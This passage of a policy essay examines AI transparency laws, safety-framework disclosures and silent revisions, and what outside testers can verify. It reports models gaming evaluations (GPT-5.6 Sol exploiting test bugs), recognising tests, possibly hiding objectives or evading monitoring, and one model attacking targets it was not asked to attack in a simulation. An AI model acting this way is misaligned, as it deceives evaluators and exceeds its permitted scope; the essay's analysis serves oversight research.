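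SB 53 is less vulnerable than AB 2013 to the property claim because it lets developers redact their trade secrets, but it may be more vulnerable to a free-speech claim. AB 2013 mostly requires developers to disclose facts about datasets, whereas SB 53 also requires them to assess risks, which involves judgement and prediction. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the Ninth Circuit allowed California to require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on climate-related financial risk. A developer could argue that a summary of catastrophic risk is more like the financial-risk report than the emissions figures.

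### How much the reasons for secrecy cover

The best reason for secrecy is that details of dangerous abilities can help attackers. An account of which laboratory steps a model explained correctly would show someone planning a poisoning which model to use and what to ask it. Even scores alone could help, since criminals could use them to find the model that is best at breaking into computers. Some people who want far more scrutiny of developers accept this point. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for rigorous outside audits partly because many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential.

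But attackers gain little from knowing who ran a test, how long it took, or whether the testers tried hard to get past the safeguards. Those facts would help the biologist judge whether the test was adequate. A prompt that defeats a safeguard also becomes less sensitive once the developer has fixed the weakness in every model it affects.

Publishing a test's questions can also ruin the test, because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not, and a high score may then reflect memorised answers. This is a good reason to withhold the questions and answers, but not the exam's format, number of questions or score. The same concern is also a reason to disclose training data. In a brief supporting AB 2013, CAIDP and a group of AI researchers argued that undisclosed training data can conceal this kind of contamination, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court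 to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

Developers also fear that rivals will copy their methods. xAI argued in the appeal that even a partial account of its sources could tip off competitors about what data to collect. A company that spent heavily on a better way to filter data would lose some of its advantage by publishing it, and might invest less next time. But if a rival copied a better safeguard, the public would be safer. The argument is weakest when a company wants to hide a failure, because rivals would rarely want to copy a failed safeguard, though revealing it may embarrass the company and alarm its customers.

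These reasons cover common kinds of withheld material roughly as follows.

| Withheld material | Helps attackers | Spoils the test | Helps rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that defeat safeguards | Yes, until the developer fixes the weakness | Sometimes | A little |
| Test questions and answers | Often | Yes | A little |
| Format of a test, who ran it and for how long | Rarely | Rarely | A little |
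| Test results and distance from a risk threshold | Sometimes | No | Sometimes |
| Training methods and computing power | Rarely | No | Yes |
| The fact and date of an incident | Mainly while the weakness remains | No | Rarely |

The conflict is hardest to resolve over training methods and computing power. Developers have a real commercial interest in keeping this information secret, but assessors may need it, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report.

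Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors read the confidential material and publish their conclusions. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full audit report, and everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. That could work well for training methods and dangerous test results, which outsiders could not safely or fairly read in full. There is a much weaker case for withholding the format of a test or the date of a resolved incident from the public.

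## What the published documents contain and how they change

Transparency laws leave most of the wording to developers, so developers decide how useful the documents are to outsiders. Researchers have checked which facts companies disclose, graded the promises in safety frameworks and compared successive versions of the same framework. Much of the material they examined dates from before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so it mainly shows what companies publish when no regulator can penalise them for omissions.

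### Which facts companies disclose

The broadest evidence comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest cited edition of an annual index run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. The index scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 concern what happens after release. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores.

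The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a bad score but gain little from a very good one.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models and their models' economic effects. They were more open about risk, and most reported testing for it. But no company published enough for others to repeat its tests of safeguards, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Suppose Northfield AI trained its model on the same dangerous requests it later used to measure refusals. Its 99 percent refusal rate would then mean very little, and readers of its system card could not detect the overlap.

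A company can score high without disclosing much about severe risks. The index also awards points for disclosing water use, an organisation chart and the main customers, and IBM's models are not among the most capable. A biologist worried about weapons would learn more from the few indicators on risk tests and thresholds than from the total score.

The average fell 17 points from 58 in 2024, partly because the test became harder. The researchers kept nine indicators, changed 36, often to require more specific information, and wrote 55 new ones. Only seven companies prepared their own reports for the index, down from 14, and those that did so tended to score much higher. But some companies also disclosed less. The Israeli company AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

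Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher on the index than those that did not, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. This is poor evidence that the Code made them more open. The index covers models that were on the market by May 2025, and companies prepared their reports in May and June, before the Commission published the Code. More likely, companies already inclined to disclose were also more willing to sign.

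Transparency scores depend heavily on the scoring method. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) rated xAI's documentation at about 80 percent, a very different result from the index's. Three language models searched public sources and voted on whether a company covered each topic in detail. The index was based on particular facts, which people checked, and companies could correct mistakes, so its scores deserve more weight. Still, a journalist would do much better to object to a specific missing fact, such as who tested a model before release, than to build a story on either total.

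### Test results that only one party has reported

System cards contain many test results, and an outsider who doubts one will usually want to repeat the test. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined whether outsiders could repeat the tests behind about 100,000 published results on 5,816 models. They looked for basic settings such as the prompt's wording, the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are.

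At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, test and scoring method. Where developers and outside parties had both reported a result, outside parties supplied 16.6 percent of the settings and developers supplied none.

In 98.2 percent of cases, only one party had published a result for a particular model on a particular test. Where several organisations had published results on the same measure, about half of the comparisons differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold. A model can score differently when testers give it more time or phrase the questions another way, so these differences don't necessarily mean that half of the results were wrong.

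The missing settings seriously weaken objections about accuracy. If Northfield published its prompts and settings, the researcher who disputes its 99 percent refusal rate could repeat the test and show that the figure was wrong. Without them, Northfield can reply that the researcher ran a different test.

Most of the results in this study come from ordinary tests of skills such as mathematics and programming. Tests for dangerous abilities may be better documented, but developers also have more reason to withhold the details of those tests. Some of the missing settings may appear in documents outside the researchers' database.

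### How much safety frameworks promise

To object that a developer has broken a promise, an outsider needs a promise definite enough to break. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who work or worked at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, looked for such promises in the 12 frameworks that companies had published since the Seoul summit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" doing something.

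Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, and OpenAI was second with 33 percent. G42, an Emirati company, scored 24 percent. Eight of the 12 companies scored 20 percent or less, and Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company copying the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

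| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best existing provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable and measuring it | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing the company's own decisions | 20% | 75% |

Outsiders can use the last column as a benchmark for objections of adequacy. Northfield could dismiss a demand for nuclear-industry standards as unrealistic, but it would find it harder to explain why it can't promise what a competitor has already promised. This argument works best for governance, where the gap is largest and companies can borrow methods from other industries.

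The most common gaps were in these areas:

- **Unknown risks:** no company scored above 10 percent for a process to find kinds of danger that it had not already listed.
- **Acceptable risk:** every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without any way to measure them.
- **Loss of control:** companies mostly described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply.
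- **Independent oversight:** seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk.

Many frameworks were vague about the most important decisions, including whether to pause development. Several companies also judged risk partly by comparison with competitors. If Northfield is allowed to weaken a safeguard because a rival has released a similar model without it, an outsider needs facts about both companies to show a breach. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

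These scores measure what companies wrote, not how safe the companies are. A company with careful staff and a short document would score badly, and a company could score well by setting a clear threshold that was far too high to catch a dangerous model. The criteria describe an ideal that no AI company was trying to meet in full, so 34 percent is not a failing grade in the usual sense. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Readers can check for favouritism because the researchers published their reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores.

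### What developers could say about internal use

Both SB 53 and the EU Code require developers to report on the models they use inside the company. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that neither specifies what information about these models to disclose or make public, and that there is no standard procedure for reporting on them.

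They propose a list of questions about what the models can do, what staff use them for, which safeguards apply and who is in charge. They would have developers answer whenever their internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. For a company unwilling to answer everything, they give priority to four questions:

1. Which worrying kinds of behaviour does the company watch for, and what would it do if it saw them?
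2. How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
3. What safeguards does it apply to the internal models?
4. What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question would help outsiders most because the answer includes a number they could dispute or check, which they couldn't do with a general statement about "appropriate human oversight." If Northfield reported that experts reviewed 5 percent of the changes its models made to the software that trains their successors, a specialist could argue that 5 percent was too low. If it reported 60 percent the next quarter, a journalist could ask an employee whether that was true.

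Some developers have already published information about their internal use of AI without apparent harm. OpenAI disclosed that its researchers used its programming tool, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of later versions of it. Anthropic reported that its staff widely used Claude Mythos Preview during the later stages of its development, and that it ran a 24-hour test for misaligned behaviour before giving most of them access. These examples weaken the argument that all information about internal use is too sensitive to publish, although the companies chose which facts to release.

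Charnock and colleagues would let developers publish summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They acknowledge that outsiders could rarely confirm what a company reported, but think developers have little incentive to mislead, since a written record could later be used against them. That is too optimistic for an unreleased model, because a false report may be exposed only by a leak, an accident or an official investigation.

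### Measuring the changes that companies don't announce

An outsider who relies on a framework also has to know whether it still applies. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, records edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, in an online log called the AI Policy Watchtower. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much of each revision a reader could learn from the company's own account of it.

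Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and studied 12 pairs of consecutive versions, from seven companies. Zhu traced 710 commitments through these pairs and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or added each one, or moved it to another document. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected what the commitment covered, when it applied, who was responsible, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose or what would happen as a result.

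The next step was to look for each material change in the company's changelog, announcement or other account of the revision. Three real examples show the possible outcomes:

- **Identified:** Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" as its response to a high-risk model, and stated exactly that in its changelog.
- **Partly identified:** Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and changed this to at least every 12. In its changelog it mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the discussions could become less frequent.
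- **Not identified:** OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access to its models. In the next version only an optional clause on outside evaluation remained, and none of the 12 items in its changelog mentioned the change.

Zhu calls the share of changes that a company failed to identify the "silent revision rate" and calculates it in two ways:

strict rate = (not identified + partly identified) ÷ all material changes

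lenient rate = not identified ÷ all material changes

Companies had published an account of the revision for eight of the 12 pairs. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which the companies identified 140, partly identified 134 and did not identify 118. The strict rate, which counts partly identified changes as unidentified, is 64 percent, and the lenient rate, which does not, is 30 percent. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

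Anyone with both versions of a document can find silent changes by comparing them, and software can do much of the work. But the reader has to have saved the old version, and then has to work out which edits matter. Version numbers don't always show that a document has changed. Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced a file without giving it a new label. In one, Meta narrowed its framework so that it no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones, but both files were labeled "version 1.1".

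### Whether the frameworks are getting weaker

Of the 306 material changes that Zhu traced to an existing commitment, 75 percent weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If each of those counts as an improvement, about 250 changes strengthened the frameworks and 230 weakened them, so the study does not show that frameworks have become weaker overall. But the study shows that a material revision to an existing commitment is much more likely to weaken it than to strengthen it, which matters to a watchdog group that has based a complaint on a specific commitment.

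Companies were also vaguer about the commitments they weakened than about those they strengthened, though they mentioned both kinds of change about equally often. Under the strict measure, they failed to fully identify 70 percent of the weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of the strengthened ones. Under the lenient measure, the figures were 33 and 30 percent, a gap that chance could easily explain.

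Google DeepMind, for example, revised a threshold that had referred to AI progress accelerating substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new version refers only to "historical rates", which gives an outsider no number to check. The company's announcement described the revised thresholds as "sharpened". Zhu does not accuse companies of deliberate concealment, since the people who write changelogs may be more interested in what they have added.

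Longer explanations did not make revisions much easier to follow. The most informative format was a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Zhu examined one redline in full, for a small Anthropic revision with five material changes. The redline marked all five, but the company's written summaries did not fully identify two of them. Readers of a redline must still decide which edits matter and whether they strengthen or weaken a promise.

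SB 53 requires developers to justify a material modification, and the EU Code requires a changelog, but a developer can meet both duties with a general explanation that doesn't list the individual changes. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. This would take little extra work, since a developer has to know what it changed to approve the new text. The hardest part would be agreeing on which changes are material.

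The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent for the five completed afterwards. With so few revisions, the difference may be due to chance, and one of the later five was by Naver, a Korean company that the law may not cover. The later figure also leaves out four revisions for which Anthropic published redlines, and including them would probably lower it a little. These figures give no sign that the law made revisions clearer, but it is too early to conclude that it had no effect.

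### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

The largest revision in the study is Anthropic's change from version 2.2 to version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu counted 86 material changes. Anthropic identified 28, partly identified 31 and did not identify 27, so 58 of the 86 were not fully identified, a strict rate of 67 percent. Of the 60 changes to existing commitments, 56 weakened, removed or moved the commitment.

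Anthropic announced the most important change openly. In version 2.2 it had promised to pause training a model that required its stricter ASL-3 security measures until those measures were in place. In version 3.0 it promises to delay a highly capable model for safety reasons only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a similar one. Anthropic discussed the change at length in its announcement, saying it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments". Anyone who thought the new rule too weak could respond to the company's reasons the same day.

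Anthropic was less clear about when it would test its models. Version 2.2 required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months' worth of improvements. Anthropic announced it would now publish risk reports every three to six months, but did not mention that it had dropped the fourfold trigger. A model that improved very quickly might have triggered an assessment sooner under the old rule than under the new schedule.

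Other changes did not appear in the announcement. Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might require stronger safeguards than its basic ones. A researcher who complained in March that Anthropic had not updated the list would have been relying on that dropped promise. Anthropic also moved its plans for security audits into another document and made them less specific. Version 2.2 had described tests by well-known outside experts and audits of a sample of security controls. In the other document, Anthropic states that it regularly tests its controls and has them independently reviewed.

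This example also shows a weakness in the silent revision rate, which gives every material change the same weight, so the end of the pause pledge counts no more than a minor change to a reporting procedure. A company could score well by listing dozens of small edits and leaving out the one that mattered. Anthropic did roughly the reverse, which most readers would probably consider better.

Anthropic was less open about an earlier change to its commitment on pausing. In its original 2023 policy, the company promised to pause scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In October 2024 it changed this to a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of that change in the company's account. Anthropic has published redlines for five other revisions, but not for these two.

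### A second framework for the law

Since December 2025 Anthropic has also had a Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic appears to have written it with SB 53 in mind, because the section on revisions follows the statute almost word for word and adds a promise to keep a changelog. By July 2026 the changelog listed four versions, but the three earlier ones were no longer on the site that had hosted them.

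Outsiders can therefore read Anthropic's description of each change but can't check it. In June 2026, for example, the company reported that it had revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A biologist couldn't tell whether the new threshold was higher or lower without a copy of the old version, which Zhu could not retrieve. Anthropic may still be complying fully with SB 53.

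Having two frameworks also makes it harder to argue that a developer has breached SB 53. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy, it could argue that the law refers to its compliance framework instead. The attorney general could reply that both documents describe how the company manages catastrophic risk, and might still be able to show that the company had misled the public. OpenAI similarly has two frameworks, the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May 2026 and its older Preparedness Framework. Before complaining to an official, a watchdog group should find out which document contains the promise and whether the company treats that document as the framework SB 53 requires.

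### How reliable the count is

"Silent Revision" has one author, Zhu, and no other person independently coded the changes. Versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the first round of coding and the later checks. Zhu, who had also formed the hypothesis and written the coding rules, then settled the disputed cases. There is no evidence that Claude favoured Anthropic, but using human coders would have removed any doubt about this.

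In the checks, agreement was good on which commitments had changed and in what direction, but much lower on whether a company had announced a change. On announcements, two other Claude models scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's final codes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A common rule requires at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions.

The strict rate, which counts every material change that companies did not fully identify, is more reliable than the lenient rate, which counts only those they left out entirely. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67 percent to 64, but the lenient rate fell from 53 percent to 30 because many changes moved from "not identified" to "partly identified". It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that companies failed to fully identify more than half of their material changes, but the share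 they left out entirely could be well above or below 30 percent.

Splitting one promise into several also raises the count. When Zhu treated each section of a framework as a single unit, the strict rate was 49 percent and the lenient rate was 20 percent. The study doesn't compare AI companies with other industries, so it can't show whether they are unusually bad at explaining revisions. Zhu did release the collected texts and every coding decision, so a company that disagrees can point to the exact entry it thinks is wrong, while few of the developers' own test results can be challenged in this way.

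### Which objections the documents can support

The published documents give the most support to objections of adequacy. A critic can quote a vague threshold, point to a competitor's more precise one and make the whole argument in public. She can also object to a weakened promise if she notices the change. But she can usually judge only the rule, because to argue that a safeguard fails in practice she would need test details that most developers do not publish.

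Outsiders can also sometimes object that a company has broken its commitments, mainly when it has failed to do something the public would see. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Anyone could see that the card was missing, but no transparency law penalised the omission at the time.

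In June 2026, after California's SB 53 took effect, xAI made 44 material changes to its framework by Zhu's count, and weakened, removed or moved 24 commitments. One change replaced a numerical limit on how often a model could give dishonest answers in a particular test with a general statement about acceptable risk. Zhu found no published account of the revision. If xAI never published a justification, it may have missed the law's 30-day deadline for doing so. Zhu doesn't claim that xAI broke the law, and the company could answer that it gave its reasons somewhere Zhu did not look, or that the revision was not a "material modification". But a watchdog group could ask the state's attorney general to investigate without having any inside information.

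Outsiders will find it much harder to prove that a company breached its own standard if the company has removed that standard. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI dropped those thresholds from the final version in August, a month after it released the model. Critics could hold xAI to even less under the final version than under the draft, which may never have been binding.

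The documents are least useful for challenging the accuracy of a company's claims. Readers can sometimes catch a company contradicting itself, as when it calls a threshold "sharpened" after removing the number from it. They can't test claims about a model before its release. Even afterward, without the original prompts and settings, they may only be able to show that they got a different result.

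## What independent checks can and cannot confirm

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and reported that the model could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, but could not do the harder work of developing new ones. A mistake about this could kill many people. Outsiders can check some, but not all, of the steps that led Anthropic to its conclusion.

### One claim about chemical and biological weapons

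Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 uses two thresholds, CB-1 for making known weapons and CB-2 for novel weapons. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but concludes that it falls short of CB-2.

A biologist who doubts the second conclusion would start with the wording of the threshold, which they can dispute without testing anything. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on a site that tracks companies' terms, describes the change in version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The older wording was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Now a model reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to reach, because a model might greatly help a competent team without being able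 to replace a world-leading specialist.

Next she would want to know which tests Anthropic ran. In its summary, the company argues mainly that Opus 5.5 performed much like an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. She would therefore have to read Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, where the company reached the same conclusion with some uncertainty. That judgement depended heavily on a few experts who worked with the model and assessed its advice. If they were wrong about Mythos 5.1, Anthropic is probably wrong about Opus 5.5 too.

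She would also ask how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. In one automated test of biological design, Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). Human participants had two to three hours. She can read those limits but can't tell whether the model would have done better with ten million tokens. Anthropic could answer that by publishing its scores at several token limits.

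Outsiders would need the transcripts and the experts' notes to see what the model got wrong. System cards normally only summarise these, for understandable security reasons. Without them, outsiders have to accept Anthropic's judgement that the weaknesses were serious enough to rule out CB-2.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside evaluators, METR and Frontier Design, that tested the model before release. But in the system card's summary, Anthropic cites outside testing only for its conclusion about the model's ability to do AI research. METR's tests covered AI research, not weapons.

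Anyone can buy access to the model, so the biologist could try to test it herself, but the public version has extra safeguards on biological topics. If it refuses her questions, she learns only that the safeguards work on those questions, not what the model could do without them. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that organisations can apply to Anthropic for an exception if the safeguards hinder their biological research. If she sought an exception, the company whose claim she doubts would decide whether she could test it.

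### What each level of access can test

Outside checkers can have different kinds of access, and a checker with excellent access of one kind may still be unable to test a simple claim that requires another.

| Access | What a checker can test | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public use of the released model | Whether safeguards hold, and whether ordinary answers match the developer's description | The model's abilities without safeguards, and anything about unreleased models |
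| Deeper use, for example of a version without safeguards or with its full reasoning visible | What the model can do when testers try hard | Whether the developer's own tests gave the results it reported |
| The model's internal workings | Signs of deception or other properties that answers may not reveal | How far to trust the methods, which are still immature |
| Company records and staff | Whether the developer followed its framework and reported its results accurately | Anything that staff never recorded or decided not to share |

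When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it the final model, a version without the usual protective restrictions, the model's raw reasoning and written answers to a questionnaire. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5's capabilities over ten business days with five tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

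Outside evaluators can learn a lot about a model's abilities in ten days of access to it, but not whether the company ran the tests it had promised. An auditor might settle that in an afternoon by reading the company's records and interviewing two members of staff. Outsiders alleging a breach therefore often need access to the company more than to the model.

Checking claims about internal use requires access to the developer's internal systems as well as to the model. METR points out that developers may train models in ways that merely teach them to evade the company's monitoring. It says that testing a model before release cannot rule this out, because the checker would need deep access to those systems.

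### The argument that tests of behaviour are not enough

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that for the gravest risks the problem goes beyond poor tests or stingy access. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Laws increasingly expect evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, shows no early signs of escaping control and has only limited catastrophic abilities.
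2. Today's checks mostly examine what a model does in tests and what its developer writes about it.
3. A model that concealed a dangerous property during tests would leave the same record as a model that never had it.
4. Studying a model's internal workings might distinguish the two, but independent checkers rarely have the access, and the methods are not ready to do the job alone.

They conclude that tests of behaviour, however well designed, cannot support these claims. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check or if the evidence does not justify the claim, though a fragile claim may still be true.

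The first premise is overstated for California, where a developer can comply with SB 53 without proving that its model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu partly accept this, since they distinguish what satisfies a law from what an outsider could verify. They compared 21 laws and other instruments but checked only four against the original text. SB 53 was one of the four, yet they write that it dropped the civil penalties in SB 1047, when it has its own.

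The second premise fairly describes most outside testing, including METR's work on Opus 5.5. The third is the most important. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective. If the model would always pass the tests with or without one, a pass leaves her estimate at 20 percent.

Tests for hidden objectives are useful unless models conceal those objectives perfectly. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and testers catch half of them and never wrongly flag the others. The 100 they miss pass, along with the 800 that have no hidden objective. When a model passes, the reader's estimate of the chance that it has a hidden objective falls from 20 percent to 100 out of 900, or about 11 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real detection rate, which is a large part of the problem.

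Anthropic's CB-2 claim fits the argument only partly. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a test can show a model has an ability, because the testers see the model use it. They also accept that tests are often enough to support claims about narrow limits on ability, but not claims about limits on catastrophic ability. A sensible reading is that failing to find an ability is stronger evidence when skilled people have tried hard to find it. If so, the biologist's question about the testers' budget is more useful than a general complaint that tests prove nothing.

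There is some good evidence that looking inside a model can help detect deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which a simple statistical detector, applied to a model's internal activity, caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. But in practice, if only 100 of a million responses were deceptive, the detector would flag nearly all of them along with about 10,000 honest ones, so only about one flag in 100 would be correct.

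Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their proposal is that internal evidence could become a new source of false confidence. A detector might give reliable results without measuring what causes the dangerous behaviour. They answer that checkers should combine three methods and trust the results only when all three agree. If even this does not work, they say governments should demand narrower safety claims.

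A developer can limit the harm from a model without knowing what the model is like inside, and this is the best reply to Seth and Sankarapu's paper as a whole. The developer can restrict what the model may access, monitor its actions and require human approval for dangerous ones. An outsider would then check whether those controls work even if the model tries to get around them. Seth and Sankarapu answer that this is a different question from the legal one, which they take to be about the model itself. But SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, and good controls reduce risk whatever a model's hidden objectives may be. The reply is therefore stronger than they allow, although an outsider can't inspect a company's controls or its model from its website.

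Seth and Sankarapu also propose a trial in which a developer makes a precise claim, such as that its model refuses detailed requests for help with biological weapons. An independent verifier would reproduce the evidence inside a secure computing environment that keeps the model's weights sealed. The verifier or another independent body would set the minimum standards without negotiating them with the developer. The verifier would also publish a report whether or not the claim held up, which would help outsiders a good deal. For now, Seth and Sankarapu think the simplest parts of the trial are practical only for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and that the full version is not yet feasible for the largest models.

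### When a result depends on the scoring

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how uncertain even a direct measurement of ability can be. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the evaluation used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

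One model cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same standard setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy to score better. METR's estimate for the model depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
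|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure seems right because the model has not done the task, but it understates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly. Excluding these attempts avoids both that error and the error of crediting the model with tasks it did not do. However, it left METR with no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

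After its own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed, METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores shared by OpenAI. The conclusion may well be right, but METR had to rely partly on the company it was checking.

Some uncertainty is normal in this work. In an earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR put the time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The highest figure is less than five times the lowest, while the highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is more than 20 times the lowest. Measurement problems seem to be becoming more common. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in the full title of their November METR report on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,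 that the abilities most relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

An objector could easily mislead people by citing only one of these numbers. A journalist might report that OpenAI's model can do nearly seven weeks of work unaided, and a spokesperson might answer that the real figure is 11 hours. Both figures come from METR, but METR did not conclude that either was right. METR's published explanation of how it scored the attempts is more useful to outsiders than any of the estimates.

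### Models that recognise a test

Test results are also less informative if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's statement that the model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that awareness of being evaluated may be more common than the company believes.

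A tester who sees a model behave well can't be sure that it will do so after release. The model may have detected the test and behaved better because of it, although detecting a test does not necessarily have that effect. An outsider reading the score knows even less than the tester about how realistic the test was.

OpenAI has tried to get around this by using real work. Transformer describes how OpenAI researchers took actual conversations with an earlier model and replaced its responses with ones from GPT-5.6 Sol. In coding tasks from OpenAI employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25 percent of cases. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this unflattering figure, but nobody outside the company could repeat the test because it uses private conversations.

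METR found the model's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected it and told METR about it, which suggested that the company would also detect something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, since the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. This is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't treat a cleaner report as good news unless they know why it is cleaner. To know that, they need information about the company's training methods and internal monitoring.

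### What outside testers have added

Despite these problems, outside checkers have found things that readers of a developer's own documents could not have known. The clearest disagreement concerns a February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material so that it could review that argument. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

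In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, reviewers graded the information and reasoning behind each claim and separately recorded whether they agreed with it. They never used the grade for problems so severe that they would significantly disagree with a key conclusion. A watchdog group could therefore cite METR to argue that Anthropic had not made its case, but not that the model was dangerous.

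Governments can run tests that private groups can't. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes how, in a simulation with OpenAI's cyberattack filters switched off, the model attacked targets it hadn't been asked to attack, through software they depended on. It completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

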